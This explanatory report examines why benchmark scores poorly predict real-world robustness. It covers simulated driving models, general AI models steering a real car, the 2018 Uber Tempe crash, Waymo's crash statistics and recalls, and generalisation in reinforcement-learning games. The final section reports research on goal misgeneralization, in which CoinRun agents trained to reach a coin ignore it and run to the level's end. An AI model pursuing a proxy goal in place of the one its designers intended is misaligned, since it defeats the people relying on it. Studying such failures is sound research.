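| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | True simulator state | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8 |

On the changed routes, the seven learned models' scores fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. The four best models on the standard routes were also the four best on the changed ones, but in a different order. SimLingo dropped from second to fourth, and the gap between first and fourth shrank from 14 points to 6. As with the image classifiers, large differences between models carried over to new conditions more reliably than small ones.

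Gerstenecker and colleagues grouped the scenarios by what the car had to do. For each group, they took the harmonic mean of the driving score D and the success rate S, 2DS/(D + S), which is low if either score is low. For the four strongest models, this mean fell by 7.2% when the car had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar, by 33.6% when it had to steer around something unfamiliar, and by 53.6% when the scenario required behaviour that was rare or absent in training, such as waiting at a blocked road. The models did best when the right response was to ignore a distraction, such as roadworks in another lane.

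In most of the scenarios behind the 53.6% figure, the matched standard route has no obstacle, so the fall reflects the difficulty of the event as well as its novelty. The comparison is cleaner for the animal scenarios, since their matched routes have a pedestrian crossing in the same place.

### The wall and the missing warning sign

In the most extreme scenario, a large wall blocks the road, and the car must stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes it. In four cases out of five, the wall shows a full-size picture of a road. The four strongest models all scored about 100 on the matched routes and 0 on the wall routes. The score is a harmonic mean, which is zero whenever either part is zero, so none of these models completed a wall route cleanly, though they may have driven the approach well.

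SimLingo planned a path along the road in the picture and identified a vehicle in it. In another run it detected a wall, but tried to change lanes and crashed. TransFuser++ also failed to react, although it uses lidar, which measures the distance to a solid surface and should not be affected by a picture. It had probably learned to respond only to lidar patterns that matched familiar CARLA objects.

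Other scenarios show more exactly which cues the models had learned:

- PlanT 2.0 went from 100 to 0 on a roadworks scenario when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the big warning sign.
- TransFuser++ went from 33 to 0 when they removed the warning sign instead.
- HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, possibly because long legs look more like a pedestrian's.
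- SimLingo hit people walking along the road in 87% of cases. Its written descriptions of the scene often mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there.

When trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, TransFuser++ sometimes detected a vehicle correctly, which would count as a success on a detection benchmark, but still planned to continue at full speed.

The scores also count some fairly harmless errors. When the stop signs had snow or stickers on them, SimLingo committed stop-sign offences in 33% of scenarios, up from 6%. It still stopped, but too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

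### What the rule-based expert shows

PDMLite-F2D lost only 1.8% of its success rate on the changed routes. It follows rules written by programmers and reads the true state of the simulator, including the position of every object, so it does not have to recognise anything. Its results show that a driver with perfect information can handle the new scenarios. They do not show that rules generalise better than learning, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the rules to handle these scenarios. The results also do not show how well a rule-based car would drive if it depended on cameras.

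PlanT 2.0 is a more useful comparison because it also receives the true positions of objects but learned to drive from examples. Its success rate fell by 31.8%, so better detectors alone would not have solved the problem, at least for this model. On the fully blocked roads, its combined score fell by 69.5%, which Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the exact sizes and positions of objects in training.

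Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer directly to real roads. CARLA's graphics are only partly realistic, and the researchers describe robustness in the simulator as a necessary first step towards robustness in the world, but not enough for it. Whether it is necessary is debatable, since a car trained on real streets might brake for a real deer but not for CARLA's version of one. The seven models are also research systems trained on a limited range of simulated events, so their failures cannot be used to estimate the crash rates of driverless taxis, which companies can measure on the road.

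### Newer models on the same routes

Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, list Fail2Drive results for five models that were not in the original comparison. Their own model, BLUE, adds a small network to SimLingo that decides when the model should describe the scene in words before acting. They had found that these descriptions improved SimLingo's driving on 14.5% of Bench2Drive routes but made it worse on 23.6%. The success rates, as percentages, were:

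| Model | Standard routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0 | 75.0 | 21.1 |
| TFv6 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 24.3 |
| BLUE | 84.0 | 59.0 | 29.8 |
| BevAD | 83.3 | 68.7 | 17.6 |
| AlignDrive | 75.7 | 62.7 | 17.2 |

The best success rate on the changed routes rose from 61.1% to 75.0%, but the average relative fall among these five models is 22.0%, almost the same as before. BridgeDrive failed on 5% of the standard routes and 25% of the changed ones, so judging it by the standard routes would have underestimated its failure rate on the changed ones by a factor of five.

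BridgeDrive had the highest Bench2Drive driving score of the models compared and came first among the learned models on Fail2Drive's changed routes. BLUE was slightly ahead of BevAD on Bench2Drive and on Fail2Drive's standard routes, but almost 10 points behind it on the changed routes.

Tuning for particular benchmarks makes such comparisons harder. KE:SAI reports that earlier driving models with fully public data and training methods either use only one benchmark or need a separately tuned version for each. A high score for such a model is weak evidence of how the same version would do elsewhere. KE:SAI has released a camera-only model that trains in under a day on a single eight-processor machine, along with a command that scores one version on six benchmarks, which makes it easier to see whether a model does well on only one.

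### Four general models and a Toyota

Driving benchmarks usually test models trained to drive. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) instead gave control of a real 2022 Toyota Corolla to four general models that work with text and images: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and xAI's Grok 4.6. The models probably had no specific training for the task, which was to follow a 127-metre course between cones in a car park and stop in a marked area. A person sat in the driver's seat, ready to brake.

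A model could request camera images, stop the car, or set a direction, steering angle, speed and duration. Openpilot, an open-source driving system, turned these commands into movements of the steering wheel, accelerator and brakes. While the model generated its next command, the car kept moving until the current command's duration ended. Each model had up to three attempts in a single conversation, so it could use information from earlier attempts.

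The table gives the share of the course completed, with the distance driven in brackets. The distance, which Ramabadran and colleagues list on the project's leaderboard, includes driving off the course.

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% (67.3 m) | 100% (134.7 m) | Not needed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% (17.5 m) | 10% (27.3 m) | 45% (73.7 m) |
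| Grok 4.6 | 8% (14.4 m) | 11% (22.6 m) | 10% (22.2 m) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% (15.0 m) | 6% (15.6 m) | 6% (17.1 m) |

Only Astra finished. It reached the final area after 4 minutes and 44 seconds, and the run ended at 5 minutes and 22 seconds. *Obecná AI poprvé odřídila skutečné auto do cíle*, a report by the Czech motoring site Auto.cz, puts Astra's average speed at about 1.5 km/h, slower than walking pace. Ramabadran and colleagues estimate that a person would need well under a minute. In all ten failed attempts, the person in the driver's seat had to brake.

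Eight attempts ended at the first turn, mostly because the model misjudged which side of a line of cones it should be on. Sol wrongly treated the cones' colours as marking the left and right edges. At the start of its third attempt, it wrote that it would ignore the colours, then drove straight ahead and failed in the same place. Astra did change its driving after its first attempt, keeping its speed commands between 0.5 and 0.8 metres per second and requesting images 33 times instead of 13.

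Delay was also a serious problem. Astra typically took 4.9 seconds after its previous action to issue a new driving command, and Fable took 22.2 seconds. The car typically travelled about 4 metres between the moment the camera took an image and the moment the car accepted the Astra command based on it. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 68 metres in 4.9 seconds. Auto.cz notes that openpilot's own driving model updates its plan 20 times a second.

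The ranking of the four models is uncertain, because Ramabadran and colleagues ran only one series of attempts with each. Each model also ran in its own company's software or another firm's coding tool, which affected how quickly it could respond. Some mistakes were partly due to the car, whose steering was too limited for tight turns. In Sol's third attempt, the car reached 2.8 metres per second, although Sol's command was for 1.

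The scoring was generous in counting progress as long as the car stayed within 4 metres of the centre of the course. On an ordinary street, an error of that size could put the car on the pavement or in front of oncoming traffic. With a limit of 3 metres, Astra's first attempt would have scored 17% instead of 49%.

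## Driverless cars on public roads

Tests in simulators and car parks can reveal how a driverless car fails, but only records from real traffic can show how often it injures people. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman 5.6 seconds after its sensors first detected her. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles. But Waymo has had to correct its software because its cars set off too early beside school buses, drove into floodwater and entered closed roadworks.

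### The Tempe crash

The Uber crash is relevant here because investigators published enough detail to show which failures better detection could have prevented. It is not an example of a company trusting an image benchmark, since Uber was testing the car on public roads and had a person at the wheel because it expected the software to make mistakes.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had access to the car's recorded data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, including a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Just before 10 p.m., it was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a dry, street-lit road. A 49-year-old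 woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It used the object's class and earlier positions to predict what the object would do. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane, and it treated an "other" object as standing still. But whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the earlier positions, which were its evidence of the direction in which the object was moving.

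| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
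| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software kept treating her as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Even if the software had classified her correctly, it could have predicted that she would cross only if it kept that classification while it measured her speed, because it assigned no destination to pedestrians away from crosswalks.

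### The last 1.2 seconds

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency for the first time. Uber defined an emergency as any situation requiring the car to brake harder than 7 m/s², or to change its braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the software checked the hazard, or the operator could take over, but the software did not warn the operator.

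After the delay, the software would brake up to its limits only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation shows what the delay cost. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds, starting at 19.3 m/s. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². If full braking had begun after 0.3 seconds, about 16.4 metres would have remained, and the speed at impact would have been

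√(19.3² − 2 × 9.0 × 16.4) ≈ 8.8 m/s,

or about 20 mph instead of 39. With a correct prediction a little over 2 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped within Uber's own braking limits. Its sensors had detected her more than 3 seconds before that point.

### What a detection score could have shown

A test that included people pushing bicycles across dark roads could have shown that the software misclassified them. Low average precision on such a test would have been a useful warning, because a stable "pedestrian" label might have led to a correct prediction.

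However, the score is calculated for each picture separately, so it cannot measure the effect of a label changing from one moment to the next. A system that had labelled the woman a vehicle throughout would also have scored zero for finding pedestrians, but it would have kept her tracking history and might have detected that she was moving sideways.

A score based on camera pictures would also have missed much of what the car could sense. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera recordings only about 2 seconds before impact, whereas radar and lidar had detected her more than 3 seconds earlier. (The NTSB found that a person at the site could see considerably farther than one of these recordings suggests.)

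No detection score could have revealed the one-second delay, the rule against braking hard just to reduce the force of a collision, or the fact that Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic, since two of the three cars in the IIHS night-time tests hit the dummy in most trials. Still, the results suggest that Uber had removed a safeguard that might have saved the woman's life.

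### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the crash's probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Phone records show that she was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. She last looked down 6 seconds before impact, for about 5 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

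The NTSB also said Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It blamed all three failures on Uber's inadequate safety culture. The operator had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely reviewed how they behaved. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed were the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

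Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 version. Uber reported that the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. But that version contained other changes, and its developers already knew about the crash. The simulation is good evidence that software could have prevented this collision, but weak evidence of how the new version would handle other unfamiliar situations.

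### What a clean record can prove

Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If every trip was a full lap, they had covered about 560,000 miles. Uber's list of earlier crashes includes none in which its car hit a pedestrian, but this record could prove little about the risk of hitting one.

Suppose a car has an average of λ events per mile and the events are independent. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

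e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n miles with no events, the upper bound on the event rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n per mile, because a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance at any higher rate. The true rate could be much lower.

Uber's record of 560,000 miles could not have ruled out a rate as high as 5.4 pedestrian collisions per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 93 crashes that injured pedestrians over the 271.3 million miles its cars have driven, or 0.34 per million. The upper bound for Uber is about 16 times that rate.

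Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to deaths. The two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, used the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

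Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive to measure a rate precisely or show a moderate improvement:

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
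| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

(The last row assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.)

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before their release. Its estimates of the test miles needed are large but still optimistic, because they treat the human rates of crashes, injuries and deaths as known and fixed. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

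The calculation also assumes that future driving will resemble past driving. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that their argument assumes no change in the system or in how people use it. When a company updates its software or moves to a new city, its past miles become weaker evidence of how safely its cars will drive.

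Road records have an important advantage over benchmarks because they measure actual harm from the whole system, including its brakes, its maps and the company's decisions about when to keep cars off the road. But benchmarks make it easier to compare versions, because researchers can score two versions of a detector on identical pictures in a day, while two versions of a driverless car never meet exactly the same traffic.

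### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The rates are per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
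| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

In the first row, Waymo had 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, since even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for a count of 3, about 9, is 85% below 58. The count could be slightly low, because Waymo includes only crashes for which a police report confirms a serious injury or death, and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Adding three crashes would lower the reduction to about 90%.

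The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an estimated 404 for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, which made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 of these, compared with 169 for human drivers. These totals do not show which vehicle hit the other.

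Peer-reviewed research by Waymo found a similar pattern over 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. The research is not independent, but Waymo publishes the data needed to reproduce its comparisons.

The insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles in a study with Waymo that had not yet completed peer review. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

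### The human baseline

Waymo builds its estimate for human drivers from police reports and traffic counts. It uses passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the parts of each county where its own cars drive most. These are the rates for crashes with any reported injury, per million miles:

| Area | Waymo's distance (million miles) | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
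| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's rate is fairly similar in every city, but the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the human rate in Phoenix, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on the human estimate. Waymo's rate is lower whichever city's human rate is used, because its highest rate, in Los Angeles, is 56% below the lowest human rate, in Phoenix.

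Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upwards because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to Waymo.

Comparisons with human drivers also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. A company that operates one of the vehicles in a collision counts one crashed vehicle. Waymo therefore compares crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the lower figure would overstate Waymo's crash rate relative to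 that of human drivers.

Hawkins (2026), a transport journalist, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. The company's description of its methods confirms several gaps:

- The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles.
- It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed to them.
- It does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are generally higher late at night.
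- It combines all the software versions that Waymo has used without a human driver.

The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, attentive friend would want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles those drivers cover. The overall average is more appropriate for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, because its streets already contain both good and bad drivers.

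Waymo's total distance is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but this does not show that its death rate is lower than human drivers'. That figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together. The human death rate Kalra and Paddock use also covers all vehicles and roads nationwide, including freeways. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison of deaths.

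Evidence is accumulating much faster than it could in 2016. Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so the cars covered roughly 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, they would need about 25 days without a serious injury or death to show that a new software version caused these no more often than human drivers do. To show the same for deaths alone, against the 1.09 rate, they would need about 16 months without a death. People on the road would bear the risk while Waymo gathered this evidence.

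Waymo's record is strong evidence that cars with imperfect detectors can have a low injury rate. It does not show whether a benchmark could have predicted that rate, since Waymo's safety data do not include detection scores. The low rate also cannot be credited to the detectors alone, because the cars use several kinds of sensor, drive in chosen areas, and can request information from a remote worker in unusual situations.

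### Three recalls

In December 2025, Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Its cars sometimes stopped, or started to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but then set off while these signals were still active. The recall consisted entirely of a software update, which all the affected cars had received by the time Waymo filed the report.

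Flooded roads led to another recall in 2026. During severe weather in San Antonio on 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo entered an impassable, flooded section of road, according to Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads, a car might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross. The recall affected 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

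The third recall followed incidents at freeway roadworks. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo then cut back its freeway driving, according to Quartz (2026), but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. The company's safety board approved a recall on 8 June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) warns that driving at speed in these zones increases the risk of collisions. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo began updating their software on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the federal summary.

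As in Tempe, detection was often not the main problem. The cars beside school buses had already responded to the bus, and the recall report on flooding describes what a car might do after detecting the water. The construction-zone failures may have been partly failures of detection. The Washington Times quotes the federal report as attributing them to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Some of the simulated cars in Fail2Drive also failed at roadworks when familiar cones or signs were missing.

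The recalls are consistent with Waymo's low injury rate. A car can pass a school bus illegally many times before a child steps out in front of it, so a dangerous fault may cause no injuries for a long time. Two of the recalls also involve driving that the crash comparison doesn't cover, because it excludes freeways and San Antonio is not one of its five areas.

The incidents also show how errors can cluster across a fleet. Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately, but thousands of Waymo cars share the same software, so a single flaw can affect many of them on the same day, as it did with the seven cars in the Bay Area. This weakens the assumption of independent events behind the 3/n bound, because a long clean record may only mean that the fleet has not yet met the conditions that trigger a shared fault. But once engineers have corrected the fault, they can update every car, which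 no one can do with human drivers.

### Safety cases and operating limits

Waymo uses internal approval rules and a safety case, not its crash comparison, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo says its safety case covers the system, the methods and measures used to test it, and the results. The main claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Engineers break this claim down by hazard, set a standard for each, and check the evidence against it before release. For flooding, the claims might be that the car recognises deep water, that it stops in time at any speed it is allowed to drive, and that the company withdraws cars before a severe storm. A good detection score would support only the first.

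A safety case also depends on the operating limits, meaning the places, speeds and conditions in which a company allows its cars to drive. Uber restricted its tests in Tempe to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. It allowed driving at night and on roads where people might cross away from a crosswalk. Such crossings were foreseeable on Mill Avenue, where a brick pattern between the two carriageways looked like a footpath and signs told people not to cross. Uber could have designed the software to expect them, or kept the car off that road until it had done so. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a limit of 25 mph.

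Tighter limits on where and when driverless cars drive can make them safer, but they also affect comparisons with human drivers. If a company keeps its cars parked during storms, its crash rate excludes some of the most dangerous driving, which the human average includes. The low crash rate is valid only within those limits, so a company that expands to snowy cities or more freeways needs new evidence for those conditions.

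Someone also has to check the company's argument. Waymo says its process includes independent analysis of its safety case. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that federal regulators require every company testing automated cars on public roads to submit a safety assessment, and evaluate whether the safeguards it describes are adequate. At the time, submitting one was voluntary, and Arizona had no process for reviewing a developer's safety plans before allowing tests on its roads.

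## Reinforcement learning on new game levels, and robots in changed scenes

A company can set sensible operating limits only if it knows which changes its system can handle. Researchers can test this in video games and robot simulations, where they can change one thing at a time and repeat a test thousands of times. In a simple platform game, agents succeeded on 99% of their training levels but only 67% of new ones. Three robot-arm models completed about 95% of the tasks in a popular simulated benchmark, but fewer than 20% after researchers moved the camera. However, a drone that learned to fly largely in simulation has won races against human champions.

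### How agents learn, and where researchers test them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which might be the points the action earned. A training algorithm gradually changes the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward. Most algorithms give less weight to later rewards, counting a reward k steps away at γᵏ of its value. With γ = 0.999, a coin 500 steps away counts about 0.61 times as much as a coin collected now.

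Early game benchmarks usually had no separate test set, so researchers trained and scored an agent in the same game. The best-known of these benchmarks, the Arcade Learning Environment, contains dozens of Atari 2600 games. Researchers use it to compare learning algorithms by checking whether each one can learn many games without special knowledge of any. Testing an agent in its training game is reasonable for that purpose, but a high score in Space Invaders is little evidence that the agent could cope with a slightly different version of the game.

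### Atari games that always play out the same way

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, so in almost every game the same actions from the start lead to the same result. An agent can therefore get a high score by memorising a sequence of moves, without using the picture on the screen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed this with the Brute, an algorithm that relies on memorisation. It records the sequences of actions it has tried, follows the best one, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier test with a different scoring method, the Brute had beaten the best learning algorithm of the time on 45 of 55 games.

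To expose this kind of memorisation, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. At each step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the one the agent chose. If an agent keeps choosing the same new action, the chance that it is delayed by three or more steps is only 0.25³, or about 1.6%. A player who watches the screen can adjust to such delays, but they soon disrupt a memorised sequence of actions.

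These are average scores for the Brute and for DQN, an early method that combined reinforcement learning with a deep neural network:

| Game | Brute, ordinary game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, ordinary game | DQN, sticky actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
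| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On Asterix, the Brute scored nearly twice as much as DQN in the ordinary game but only a tenth of DQN's score with sticky actions. Choosing between them by the ordinary score would have meant picking an agent that could not handle a slight delay. DQN's score barely fell, which suggests that it was responding to the screen. Machado and colleagues did not want sticky actions to make the games harder for such agents, and they mostly succeeded, although Sarsa(λ), a simpler learning algorithm, lost almost a fifth of its score on Asterix and on Space Invaders.

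Other researchers adopted the change. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), for instance, used sticky actions with 25% probability in all its experiments. But sticky actions disturb only the agent's moves and leave the levels unchanged, so an agent can still learn their layouts.

### Levels the agent has never seen

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) separated training levels from test levels in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level from a number. The agent starts at the far left, must avoid obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a single coin at the far right. The program can produce billions of levels, so the researchers could train agents on anything from 100 levels to an effectively unlimited supply and test them on new ones.

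The table gives the percentage of levels completed by two kinds of network, averaged over five training runs. Every agent trained for the same number of steps.

| Training levels | Smaller network, training | Smaller network, new levels | Larger network, training | Larger network, new levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
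| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, the larger network scored 33 points higher on those levels than on new ones. When it was trained on 16,000 levels, the gap was 0.3 points. As the smaller network's training set grew from 100 levels to 16,000, its training score fell by 10 points while its score on new levels rose by 21. Someone who saw only the training scores would therefore have chosen the agents that did worst on new levels.

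The new levels came from the same program as the old ones, so testing on them involves no distribution shift, as in an ordinary ImageNet test. The older practice of scoring agents on their training levels was a weaker test still. The results are encouraging about what training can achieve, since enough variety almost eliminated the gap, but the amount needed depends on the task. In a maze game, the same researchers still found an 11.7-point gap with 16,000 levels and needed about 128,000 to close it. Robotics companies cannot match that number with real kitchens, which are much harder to rearrange than mazes are to generate.

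*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 16 games with the Procgen benchmark. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on new ones. Larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels.

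One of their experiments imitated the Atari arrangement. The agent always played the same levels in the same order and had to complete each one before moving on. Agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but their scores collapsed when the researchers put the levels in random order. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the games.

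### A coin in an unusual place

A level generator varies only what its author programmed it to vary. CoinRun's layouts and obstacles change from level to level, but the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Similarly, in the toy example of Geirhos and colleagues, shape and position both separated the stars from the moons.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels, then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach to test which rule they had learned. The agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

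A success rate alone could have hidden this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, a rate that could be mistaken for that of a fairly good agent having trouble with harder levels. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the route to the end. The trained agent could have gained the extra 3.6 points simply by avoiding monsters and lava better, and it carried on past the coin when it did not happen to touch it.

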